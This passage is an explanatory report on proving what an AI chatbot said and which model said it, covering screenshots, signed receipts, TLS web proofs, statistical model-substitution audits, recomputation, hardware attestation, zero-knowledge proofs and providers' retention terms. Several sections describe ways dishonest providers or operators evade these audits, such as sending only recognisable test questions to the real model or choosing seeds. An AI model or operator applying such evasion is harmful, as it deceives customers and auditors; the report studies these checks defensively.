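There is little published evidence of real use. Both Xing and colleagues and Ojewale and colleagues built prototypes, and Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots only on a test network. One of the projects they cite, a log for agents built with the LangChain toolkit, was still looking for early users in 2026. Programmers tried recent changes to the vCon format at a hackathon in Vienna in July, according to the IETF's *vCon* (2026).

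Bindschaedler and colleagues also cite Amazon's CloudTrail, a service in everyday use that logs activity in customers' cloud accounts. It issues a chain of digest files that customers can use to check whether the logs have changed. However, it doesn't record what a chatbot told a user, and customers have to trust Amazon, which runs it.

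## Can a user prove to others what a provider's service said?

The designs in the previous section work only if the provider builds them into its service. The tenant who relied on the answer "one month" and lost a deposit probably has only a screenshot, an exported file or a shared link.

Faking a screenshot of a conversation takes no skill in image editing, because common browsers include tools for changing the text on a displayed page. In May 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab demonstrated this with a ChatGPT answer that explained in one sentence why signed records of origin matter for AI-generated content. The lab changed the answer in the browser to "I don't know ... It doesn't, maybe?" and took another screenshot, which looks just as real. A screen recording that starts after the edit would show the same false text. An export is usually an unsigned file that anyone can change in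 a text editor.

A shared link is better evidence, because the reader loads the page from the provider's own site. But the provider can change the page or take it down. The page may also leave out instructions that the user saved in the account settings. For example, a user could save an instruction to answer every question about notice with "one month", then share a link to an answer that the service did give, but only because the user had told it to.

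### Why a recording of the connection doesn't help

The tenant's browser connected to the chatbot over TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". TLS encrypts the traffic and checks the server's identity, but it doesn't require the server to sign the data it sends, as Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*. A recording of the encrypted traffic is therefore not strong evidence of what the chatbot said.

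When the connection opens, the browser picks a secret number c and the server picks a secret number s. They exchange the values c·G and s·G, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve. Working out c from c·G is infeasible. Each side combines its own secret with the other side's public value, and both get the same result:

c · (s·G) = s · (c·G)

Both sides derive the same session keys from this result. The server signs part of this opening exchange, which lets the browser verify that it has reached the right server. After that, only the session keys are used, both to encrypt each message and to produce its authentication code, a check value that reveals any change in transit.

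The browser has the same keys as the server, so the tenant could compute a valid code for "one month" or for "three months". The browser can rely on the code because it didn't write the message itself, but an outsider can't rule out that the tenant did. The recording can therefore show that the tenant connected to the server, but not what the server sent.

### Asking the provider to sign

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab suggested that ChatGPT offer a button to download a signed file. The file could record which model wrote the answer, when, and in reply to which prompt, as well as whether a safeguard had replaced the original answer and whether the exchange was part of a longer conversation. The Lab wanted to build on C2PA, a standard for attaching signed information about origin to images, video and audio. In 2023 the main open-source tool for C2PA had no built-in way to attach such information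 to text, and the Lab suggested PDF and XML as possible formats. It also warned that the file might reveal too much about what users had typed.

In a dispute, the prompt is probably the most important of these details. Without it, anyone could ask the model to repeat almost any sentence and get a genuine signature on it. The same problem affects another of the Lab's ideas, a shared database to which AI companies would send a fingerprint and date for everything their models generate. The public could look up a text, but a match would show only that a model had produced those words, possibly because someone asked it to. If someone had changed a comma, the search would need approximate matching to find the text.

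AEX, the proposal by Guan for signed receipts, ties each answer to its request. For a simple answer, it works like this:

1. The user's software sends the request with a random number and specifies which parts of the request the receipt must cover.
2. The provider hashes those parts together with the random number, and separately hashes the answer.
3. The provider signs the two hashes together and attaches the signature to the answer.
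4. Anyone with the request, the random number, the answer and the provider's public key can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

The random number makes a short question infeasible to guess, as in the commitments described earlier. The user's software can also mark the receipt as required. A service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

An outsider should check which parts of the request the user chose to have the receipt cover in step 1. Guan allows partial coverage because companies' own systems often add harmless details, such as a tracking number, to a request on its way. But suppose the tenant asked how much notice a lodger has to give, and chose a receipt that covers only the model's name from the request. The tenant could later present "one month" as the answer to a question about tenants, and the signature would still pass.

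If a receipt covers the whole request, it also covers any invented replies that a developer put into the history. The receipt for the latest answer therefore shows that the provider received the earlier replies, but someone who wants to prove that the model wrote one of them needs the receipt for that reply.

### Streamed answers and intermediaries

Most services send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request. Leaving out some labels, the calculation is

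chain₀ = H(request hash ‖ hash of the request after any accepted changes)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ pieceᵢ))

The provider signs the final value, which changes if a piece is missing, altered or out of order. It can also sign intermediate values, called checkpoints. If the connection breaks, the user can still prove everything up to the last checkpoint.

Checkpoints could also settle disputes over answers that a filter removes halfway through. For example, a list vanished from Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot. A checkpoint signed before the filter reacted would have proved what was in the list.

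Many requests also pass through other companies' software. Suppose the tenant used a housing charity's website, which adds instructions to each question and removes phone numbers from the answers. Under AEX, the charity signs a receipt for each change, with hashes of the text before and after. A reader can then follow the question from the tenant to the provider, and the answer back, without seeing the versions in between.

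This keeps the charity's instructions confidential, but it also hides how the charity changed the answer. Removing a phone number would produce the same kind of receipt as removing the sentence "Check your contract first." Checkpoints aren't available for an answer that an intermediary has rewritten, because they certify only the provider's original stream.

Guan includes a table of what AEX can and can't prove. This is a shortened version:

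| A valid receipt can show | It can't show |
|---|---|
| The signer linked this answer to this request | The answer is true |
| A streamed answer arrived complete and in order | Which exact version of the model wrote it |
| Named intermediaries changed the request and signed for it | The provider added no hidden prompt or search results |
| The final answer comes from the provider's original through signed changes | The changes were correct or reasonable |

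AEX works better for software that checks an answer on arrival than for a court that checks it two years later, because the provider publishes its public keys on its website and needs to keep old ones there only until the receipts expire. A careful user would save the key with the receipt, and get a timestamp or an independent copy to show that the key was the provider's.

Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Guan tested a prototype on one computer with a simulated model. All 100 timed runs passed the check, which took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds depending on the set-up. The tests didn't involve a real provider or an ordinary internet connection.

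### Does any large provider sign its answers?

No provider appears to sign ordinary answers in a way that outsiders can check. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists dozens of changes to its API between late May and early November, but no signed answers. Mutual TLS, which OpenAI made generally available in August, lets customers use certificates to prove their identity to OpenAI, but it doesn't help them prove to anyone else what answers they received. Anthropic's API returns a field named "signature", but only Anthropic can check it.

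Signing could help providers guard against forged quotations. After a fake error message circulated in June 2024, OpenAI had to explain publicly why its models could not have written it. If people expected quotations from ChatGPT to come with a signature, forgeries would be harder to pass off as real. But most genuine quotations would also lack a signature at first, so this benefit would come slowly, while any signed mistake could be used against the provider immediately.

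### A notary that can't read the conversation

A web proof doesn't need the provider's consent. The user brings in a notary, a separate party that takes part in the encrypted connection without seeing the text. This keeps the user from having the whole session key during the conversation, so the user can't forge the server's replies.

TLSNotary is a protocol for producing such proofs. Kalka and Kirejczyk work at vlayer Labs and describe it in detail. In outline:

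1. The user's software picks a secret c and the notary picks a secret n. The software sends the server the sum of their public values, P = c·G + n·G. To the server, this looks like the public value of one ordinary visitor.
2. The server combines P with its own secret s. The user and the notary each combine their secret with the server's public value, S = s·G. Their two results add up to the server's:

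   c·S + n·S = s·P

The user and a notary use multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate something together without revealing their inputs, so that each gets only its own share of the key. They use both shares to encrypt the user's question, which the notary doesn't see. When the reply arrives, they check its authentication code together and decrypt it so that only the user can read it. After the connection closes, the notary reveals its share so that the user can check that the notary did the calculations honestly. The user now has the whole key but can't use it to forge a reply, because the two have already checked the real one. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation and to the server's identity. The user chooses which parts of the conversation to reveal and can hide, for example, a password. A reader checks the revealed parts against the commitment, and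 also checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

The user can show the same proof to several people, or the person who needs convincing can act as the notary. A journalist could do this while the tenant opens the conversation, without having to trust a third party. But the journalist's readers would have to trust the journalist.

A web proof covers only a connection in which the notary took part. A tenant who discovers the mistake in June can't notarize the March connection, but can reopen the old conversation with a notary and prove what the provider's server displayed in June. That doesn't show that the text is the same as in March, but it prevents the provider from changing it undetected afterwards. Anyone could notarize a shared link in the same way.

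In September 2024 TLSNotary supported only version 1.2 of TLS, though its developers planned to add version 1.3 that year. The user also needs special software. A provider's phone app opens its own connections, so a user probably can't add a notary unless the provider changes the app.

### What web proofs cost an agent

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses web proofs to protect the public from the operator of an AI agent. Some agents trade or make decisions for a community, supposedly without human interference. But an operator who runs the agent's software can swap the model or write its answers by hand. The paper cites a case of developers impersonating their own agents for money.

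In the VET system, the operator publishes a description of the agent that lists the model, the address of its API, the notary's public key, and hashes of the code that builds each request and interprets each reply. Every decision comes with a web proof. A reader checks that the reply came from the listed address and that the request fits the published code.

Grigor and colleagues measured how long this takes with 500-byte questions and replies of about 1 KB. The table gives average times in seconds.

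| Model | Without a notary | First message with a notary | 32nd message with a notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The researchers describe the slowdown from using a notary as typically less than threefold. That holds for the first message, but by the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long as they did without a notary.

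The delay grows because each request resends the whole conversation, and a joint connection takes longer to prepare the more data it must carry. The software hides part of the delay by preparing the next connection while the current one is in use. This cut the initial set-up to about 1.5 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for a single connection large enough for six messages.

Grigor and colleagues also suggest summarizing older turns to keep requests short. This is called compaction, and it can lose the user's instructions. But if the agent's own software writes the summary into the request, the web proof covers the summary too. The office manager whose agent deleted the contract could then have checked whether the summary still included "ask before deleting anything", provided the operator revealed that part.

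Size is a bigger obstacle than speed for long tasks. The public notary in the tests accepted up to 4 KB from the user and 16 KB from the server per session. The researchers' own notaries accepted 64 KB each way, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text. Even fixing the login bug in the first section's example took about 19,700 tokens, and a full million-token context window would be about sixty times the limit.

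Web proofs are a better fit for an agent that makes occasional, short decisions. The researchers built one that trades cryptocurrency using Claude Haiku 4.5. Each decision took 5.8 seconds with a web proof and 4.2 seconds with a relay in protected hardware, but the relay handles the unencrypted text. They used the web proof for requests to the model because these contain a secret access key and possibly a confidential prompt, and used the relay for public market prices.

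### If the user and the notary collude

Kalka and Kirejczyk write that the reader of a web proof "must absolutely trust the Notary". A user and a notary who collude have both shares of the key, so they can forge any reply, as a user alone can with an ordinary TLS connection. Someone who steals the notary's signing key can also produce false proofs, and in either case the signature would look valid.

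In VET, the operator publishes the description that names the notary, but readers have reason to distrust the operator. The operator could name a friend's notary or run one under another name, so readers have to find out who runs the notary before relying on the proof.

Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several independent organizations, so that one dishonest member isn't enough to fake a record. A notary can also run in protected hardware, which makes it harder for the machine's owner to tamper with it. In their test, running it this way increased the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds, or about 12%.

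Even with an honest notary, a user can choose what to show. Models often give different answers to the same question, so someone could ask it fifty times and publish the one harmful answer with a genuine proof. An agent's operator could do the same with the agent's decisions. VET also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so the operator could present an old decision as new unless the proof includes a timestamp or a public random value from the day of the decision.

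Hiding part of the question can also mislead the reader. The tenant might reveal "How much notice do I have to give?" and hide the next line, "Reply only with 'one month'." A reader should insist on seeing the whole request apart from the login details. Even that may not be enough with a chat website, because the server may add earlier messages or saved instructions that aren't in the request. Requests to an API that doesn't store conversations are easier to judge, because each one has to include the whole history.

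### A check only the provider can run

Anthropic's check on Claude's encrypted reasoning, which the company calls preserved thinking, can look like a third kind of proof. A block of reasoning works only with the system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If a developer changes any of them and sends the conversation back, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen that option, drops the block.

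Anthropic says the check is meant to make distillation harder. According to the company, changing earlier turns is a common way to extract a model's reasoning, and a second model trained on that reasoning can gain abilities without Anthropic's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Anthropic started with new accounts, where it saw the most abuse of this kind. Accounts created before August 31, 2026 are therefore still exempt on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not on Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. The check also covers accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

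A developer could in principle demonstrate the check to a judge by sending a saved conversation back to Anthropic from the original account while the judge watches. The response lists any reasoning blocks that the API dropped or let through despite a problem. If the API accepted the conversation and listed none, that would be some evidence that nobody had changed the earlier messages. The judge would have to trust Anthropic's answer, although a web proof could show that the answer came from Anthropic's server.

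The demonstration would still be weak evidence of who wrote the conversation. The developer could have invented a reply from Claude before asking the next question. Claude's reasoning about that question would then be tied to a history containing the invented reply, and sending the same history back would pass the check.

The last answer has even less protection. Anthropic's documentation describes each reasoning block as tied to what came before it, and the answer comes after the reasoning, so someone could change "three months" to "one month" in the answer without affecting any block. A forger could also remove all the reasoning, which would leave nothing to check.

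Redaction can also remove evidence that the user needs. Anthropic tells developers who remove a password or personal data from a conversation to remove every block of reasoning after the place where that information first appears, so the evidence for everything after that place is lost. A web proof lets the user hide a password and still prove the rest.

OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning items for developers to send back, and tells them to "preserve the history that produced them". The detailed advice has the heading "Keep the prefix unchanged", where the prefix is everything earlier in the conversation. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5, was less strict. It allowed developers to shorten parts of the conversation if they left everything from the last user message to the latest tool result untouched, because the model would then have all the context it needed. OpenAI's advice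 is about helping a model continue its work, and it doesn't give outsiders a way to verify a conversation.

### Which evidence would convince whom?

| Evidence | Who has to cooperate | Who can check it | What can stay hidden | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or export | Nobody | Nobody, without another copy | Anything the user leaves out | The user |
| Shared link | The provider, by keeping the page up | Anyone who trusts the provider | Saved settings and hidden instructions | The provider |
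| Signed answer, as in AEX | The provider | Anyone with the provider's public key | Hidden prompts, and versions between intermediaries | The provider, or someone with its key |
| Web proof | A notary | Anyone who trusts the notary | Anything the user redacts, and what the provider adds | The user and the notary together, or someone with the notary's key |
| Preserved thinking | Anthropic, at every check | Anthropic | The reasoning | A developer who invents earlier replies |

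For the tenant's complaint against the provider, a signed answer would be the strongest option in the table, because the provider could hardly dispute its own signature and the tenant wouldn't need a notary or special software. But the tenant can't make the provider sign. A web proof is the only option that gives outsiders cryptographic evidence without the provider's help, but the tenant would have to arrange it before asking the chatbot about the lease, and few people will think to do that.

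A user without either can still make a shared link and ask someone with no stake in the dispute to open it on their own device and save a dated copy. That rules out an edit in the user's browser and preserves the page in case the provider later removes it. A court would still have to decide whether to believe the person who saved it.

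## Can anyone check which model produced an answer?

A signed answer or a web proof could show that the provider's server sent the tenant the words "one month", but not which model wrote them, because the model's name is just more text from the same server. ChatGPT's safety routing could leave GPT-4o's name on a reply from GPT-5, and a reseller can return any name.

Services that report the correct model name can still run the model differently. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up a lot of memory, so some companies store them with fewer digits. This is called quantization, and it makes the model cheaper to run and sometimes worse. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that run Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference version in how they called tools. A bug in Anthropic's service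 also put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. Those replies presumably all carried the correct model name.

### Asking the same question again

Retyping the question to see whether the answer is "one month" again would tell the tenant little about which model produced the original. A language model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

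Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same input. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, Qwen-3-235B ran on the same input 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different outputs. Computers round decimal numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

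Providers also retire old models and rewrite system prompts, so by the time of the dispute, the tenant may be asking a different model with different instructions.

### Comparing many answers

One answer says little about its source, but hundreds of answers form a pattern. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measure how far apart the two sets are:

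distance² = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Each term is an average over pairs of answers, and the similarity of a pair can be the number of positions where their characters match. If both sets come from the same model, the terms roughly cancel. To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random many times and measures the distance each time.

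The best tests detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, using an average of 10 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta released. Quantization or a watermark would also cause a difference, so a difference isn't necessarily fraud.

The audit of unofficial resellers cited by Guan used this test together with fingerprinting, in which a program sends chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three of the 17 resellers in depth, with eight models each. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched the wrong model:

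| Sold as | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |

GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model, so selling it as GPT-5 would be very profitable. But four of the eleven mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the customer paid for, which cost-cutting does not easily explain. In a trial with known models, the fingerprinting program wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, a rate that would produce fewer than one false alarm on average among 24 services. Either these resellers were careless about which model they served, or the program makes more mistakes in practice than it did in the trial.

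A correct match doesn't guarantee the same performance either. The model that all three resellers sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched the real one, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

These tests need few queries. The trial used 100 per service for fingerprinting and 600 for the statistical test, which missed 18.67% of substitutions. The tests are also fairly easy to evade. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a service used a different model for only a fifth of its answers, the statistical test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest service. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that a dishonest provider can also recognize unusual test questions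 and send only those to the real model. Their test uses ordinary questions and needs only one answer to each. So does *API-TAIL* (2026), which checks how often the service's answers contain words that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to produce.

None of this helps the tenant, because statistical tests need a batch of answers and measure the service only on the day of the test. Four of the 17 resellers had closed before Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, so nobody can test them now. The tests also don't reveal the system prompt, and a hidden prompt can change the answers enough to make an honest service look suspicious.

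### Recomputing an old answer

Someone who has the weights can feed the model the old input and answer and see what it would have chosen at each position. This takes one pass over the text and is several times faster than generating the answer again.

The method of Karvonen and colleagues also removes most of the randomness. Software doesn't produce truly random numbers but calculates them from a starting value called a seed. With a common way of sampling, the choice works like this:

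total for token i = model's score for i + temperature × noise for i

The model outputs the token with the highest total. Anyone who has the seed can recalculate the noise exactly. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the model gave "one" a score of 2.1 and "three" a score of 2.0, and the noise was 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.4 and 2.9, so the answer should have begun with "three". If the record has "one" instead, the gap is 0.5. A gap of 0.001 could come from rounding, but 0.5 is suspicious, and many gaps that large in one answer mean something in the record is wrong.

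In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to detect severe quantization almost perfectly, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. The method can therefore cover a single disputed answer if the answer is a few paragraphs long and the change was large, but not if the answer is only two words. The provider also has to fix the seed in advance. Otherwise, it could try seeds until the model produced the false answer, which would take about a thousand attempts if the model gives that answer one time in a thousand.

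Another approach is to save some of the thousands of intermediate numbers a model computes for each token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) stores the 128 largest from the final layer once every 32 tokens, in 258 bytes. A checker later recomputes those numbers and counts how many are clearly different. At most 28 of the 128 differed when the model and prompt were the same, even with other chips or software. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly added a system prompt, such as an instruction to praise tacos or advertise a vitamin supplement.

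This could expose a business that tightens its system prompt after a complaint and gives the investigator the new version, because the saved numbers would match only the old one. But Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect.

The saved numbers show that the model could have processed this text, but not that it wrote it. An employee could type "three months", run it through the real model and save numbers that match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues say such a match proves "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation. The seed check would probably reveal the forgery in a longer answer, so it makes sense to save the data for both checks.

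Whoever recomputes an answer needs the complete input, so they see the system prompt. They also need the model's weights. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, but for Claude or GPT the provider would have to run the check itself or give an outside expert access.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, try to avoid this. The provider records how the model scored the leading tokens, about 1 KB per token, and sends the user a commitment to that record with each answer. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, reveals itself after getting an answer, and demands a proof that the record is close to what the advertised model would have produced, while the weights stay secret. Recording slowed the service by at most 1%, but producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering.

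The method suits audits better than disputes. In the tests, it flagged a substituted model in 42–99% of answers, but a more heavily quantized one in as few as 1.3%. Guo and colleagues propose about 3,000 audits a day. If a provider cheated on a tenth of its requests, these audits would have at least a 30% chance of catching it on any one day and would almost certainly catch it within a month. They also suggest deleting the records after a set time if nobody asks for an audit, which would make later complaints impossible to check.

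Better control of rounding could make recomputation more precise. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system called Hawkeye exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. If that works for a whole model, a checker could require an exact match instead of a close one.

### Hardware that signs what it runs

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. They can also sign a statement about that software, called an attestation. A user's device could check it like this:

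1. As the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software that it loads.
2. The user's device sends a random number.
3. The hardware signs the hashes, the random number and a public key that belongs to the protected area.
4. The device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with a published list.
5. If they match, the device encrypts its question so that only the protected area can read it.

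The random number prevents the server from replaying an old attestation. The hashes identify the software but don't show what it does, so somebody has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces those hashes. The weights also need their own hash, because otherwise the attestation would show that approved software was running but not which model it had loaded.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the hashes of its server software in a log that it can only add to, and the phone sends a request only to servers that match an entry. Meta announced a similar design for WhatsApp in 2025. Both companies built these systems to keep messages private, and Apple's servers delete a request after answering it. A customer who complained three months later would have good reason to believe that the right software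 was running, but would have no record from Apple showing what the answer was.

To provide evidence in a dispute, the software in the protected area would have to sign each answer together with the hashes of the weights and the full input. The user could save that signature with the attestation and show both to a court years later. The system prompt could stay secret, because the signed statement contains only its hash. The slowdown is moderate, about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 chips according to Guo and colleagues, but a provider that uses other chips, such as Google's TPUs, might have to redesign its systems.

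The weak point is physical access. NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement about any software. This matters more when the suspect is the provider than when it is an outside hacker, because the provider has physical access to the servers.

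### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. It can then prove that a model with those weights produced a given answer from a given input. The reader can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware.

Checking can take far less work than calculating because of a trick that Rūsiņš Freivalds described in 1977. Suppose a provider claims that Y = W × X, where all three are tables of numbers with 4,096 rows and columns. The ordinary way to recompute Y takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random row of numbers r and test whether

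r × Y = (r × W) × X

This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong Y almost never passes. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea, so that the checker doesn't need W.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024, taking 388.3 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 7 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 improve on zkLLM considerably.

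Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that keeps the model's weights secret. The published figures are for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof took about 21 seconds. FlashProve is more efficient when it works on 24 prompts at a time, processing about 111 tokens per second. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the computation needed to run the model.

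*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents proofs that cover a whole reply from a 32-billion-parameter model, including the random choices and the point at which the reply stops. Proving a 4,096-token conversation took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents, and a 16,384-token conversation took 398 seconds. In exchange, each proof leaks a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely.

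| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply |
| Random sampling | Not covered | Covered |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |

By default, FlashProve checks only that a token was the model's top choice. An optional setting covers every token of a saved reply but applies a looser test. A truncated reply still passes as a shorter one, so a provider could remove a final sentence such as "Check your contract first." *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that cover a full reply.

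Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because rounding would make an exact proof impossible. This changes the model slightly. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version and the original had the same top choice for 86.3% of tokens. For FlashProve, the figure was above 90%. A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version from the start. If it answered with its ordinary software, it couldn't prove the answer later, because the whole-number version would soon produce different text.

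If the model uses whole-number arithmetic, it gives the same result on every machine, so the provider can wait until someone complains about an old answer and then produce a proof for that answer alone. The computation needed for a proof hardly matters if only one answer in a million needs one.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work by proving only parts of a calculation. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces, committed to the values at every boundary and proved five pieces in 1,259 seconds. The sample would catch a single false piece less than 2% of the time, but the checker can later demand proofs of more pieces, up to all of them, which is useful in a dispute. An outsider has to choose the pieces. Otherwise, a cheating provider could redo its commitments until the sample missed the false piece, and each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with the small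 model GPT-2.

A proof can in principle also keep the system prompt secret by treating it as another hidden input. But as with a redacted web proof, the hidden text could be an instruction to answer "one month". To guard against this, the provider would have to commit to the prompt when the model answers and, in a dispute, show it to a judge or auditor.

The proof also doesn't establish the model's name. Lim and Yong note that a commitment identifies particular weights, "not a marketing name". A provider would have to publish a dated list linking each name to a commitment, and outsiders would have to watch the list for changes.

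### What the provider would have to save

For a 500-token answer to a 5,000-token input, the provider would need to save roughly the following, assuming four bytes per token.

| What to save | Size | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model input and the answer, as tokens | 22 KB | Any recomputation or proof |
| The seed, temperature and other sampling settings | Under 1 KB | Checking that the model chose these words |
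| Intermediate numbers, as in TOPLOC | 4 KB | Detecting a different model or system prompt |
| Hashes of the weights and software, and the type of chip | Under 1 KB | Repeating the calculation with the right version |
| The attestation and a signature on the answer, if the hardware supports them | A few KB | A check without the weights |

The provider also has to keep the weights and software themselves after it retires a model. Llama 4 Maverick's weights take up about 400 GB, but one copy is enough for every conversation with that version. Records like those of Guo and colleagues would add about 500 KB per answer, far more than everything in the table.

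The seed should depend partly on a random number from the user's software, as it does in Sable, so that the provider can't choose a seed that suits it. The provider should send a signed commitment to the whole bundle with each answer. The tenant would then need to keep only that commitment, and the provider couldn't swap the model, the prompt or the seed in its file after the complaint arrived.

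## What does the law require to be logged, and how long are conversations kept?

A provider that saves seeds, hashes and attestations can settle a dispute only if it still has them when someone complains. For an ordinary chatbot, that usually depends on the company's policy, because few laws set a retention period.

### What three large providers keep

The table summarizes three providers' terms in 2026. The terms for consumer chats come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* as of November, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* as of July, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in May. The terms for developers come from OpenAI's API documentation as of November, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* as of June, and Google's *Additional usage policies* for the Gemini API.

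| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default, or 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| API traffic | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; stored conversations until the developer deletes them | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
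| Zero-retention contracts | For approved customers, with some features excluded | By agreement; a temporary option on the strongest models | For approved projects, with some features excluded |
| Flagged content | Longer if security requires it, with no fixed limit | Text for up to two years, safety scores for up to seven | Prompts for up to 90 days on Google Cloud |

Suppose the tenant from the earlier sections asked about the lease in March and lost the deposit in June. If the tenant used one of these companies' own apps and didn't delete the chat, it should still be there. If the tenant asked through a housing charity's website, the provider has probably deleted its copy by June, unless the charity chose to store the conversation with the provider. The charity's own log may then be the only record apart from any the tenant kept, and the charity has an interest in what that log contains.

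The records kept for a model can also depend on where a customer buys it. On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts to most Gemini models only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google describes logging only the prompts in these cases, so the log could contain the customer's question without the model's answer. For Claude Fable and several recent GPT models sold there, Google normally logs every prompt and response and keeps them for up to 30 days.

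Deleting a chat doesn't always remove every copy. Anthropic (2025) extended retention to five years for users who let it train on their chats. It may keep that data in de-identified form, though it won't use a deleted chat to train future models. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. These copies protect privacy better than ordinary logs, but they're of little use as evidence because the user probably couldn't ask the company to find one.

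Some parts of a record can also disappear before others. In ChatGPT Enterprise, some uploaded files can expire after 48 hours while the chat remains. If the tenant had uploaded the lease, the transcript would show a question about a document that nobody could retrieve. Similarly, Anthropic's terms allow it to keep a flagged chat's safety score for five years longer than the text. During those years, Anthropic could show that a classifier had flagged the chat, but nobody could check whether the classifier was right.

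### Contracts that promise to keep nothing

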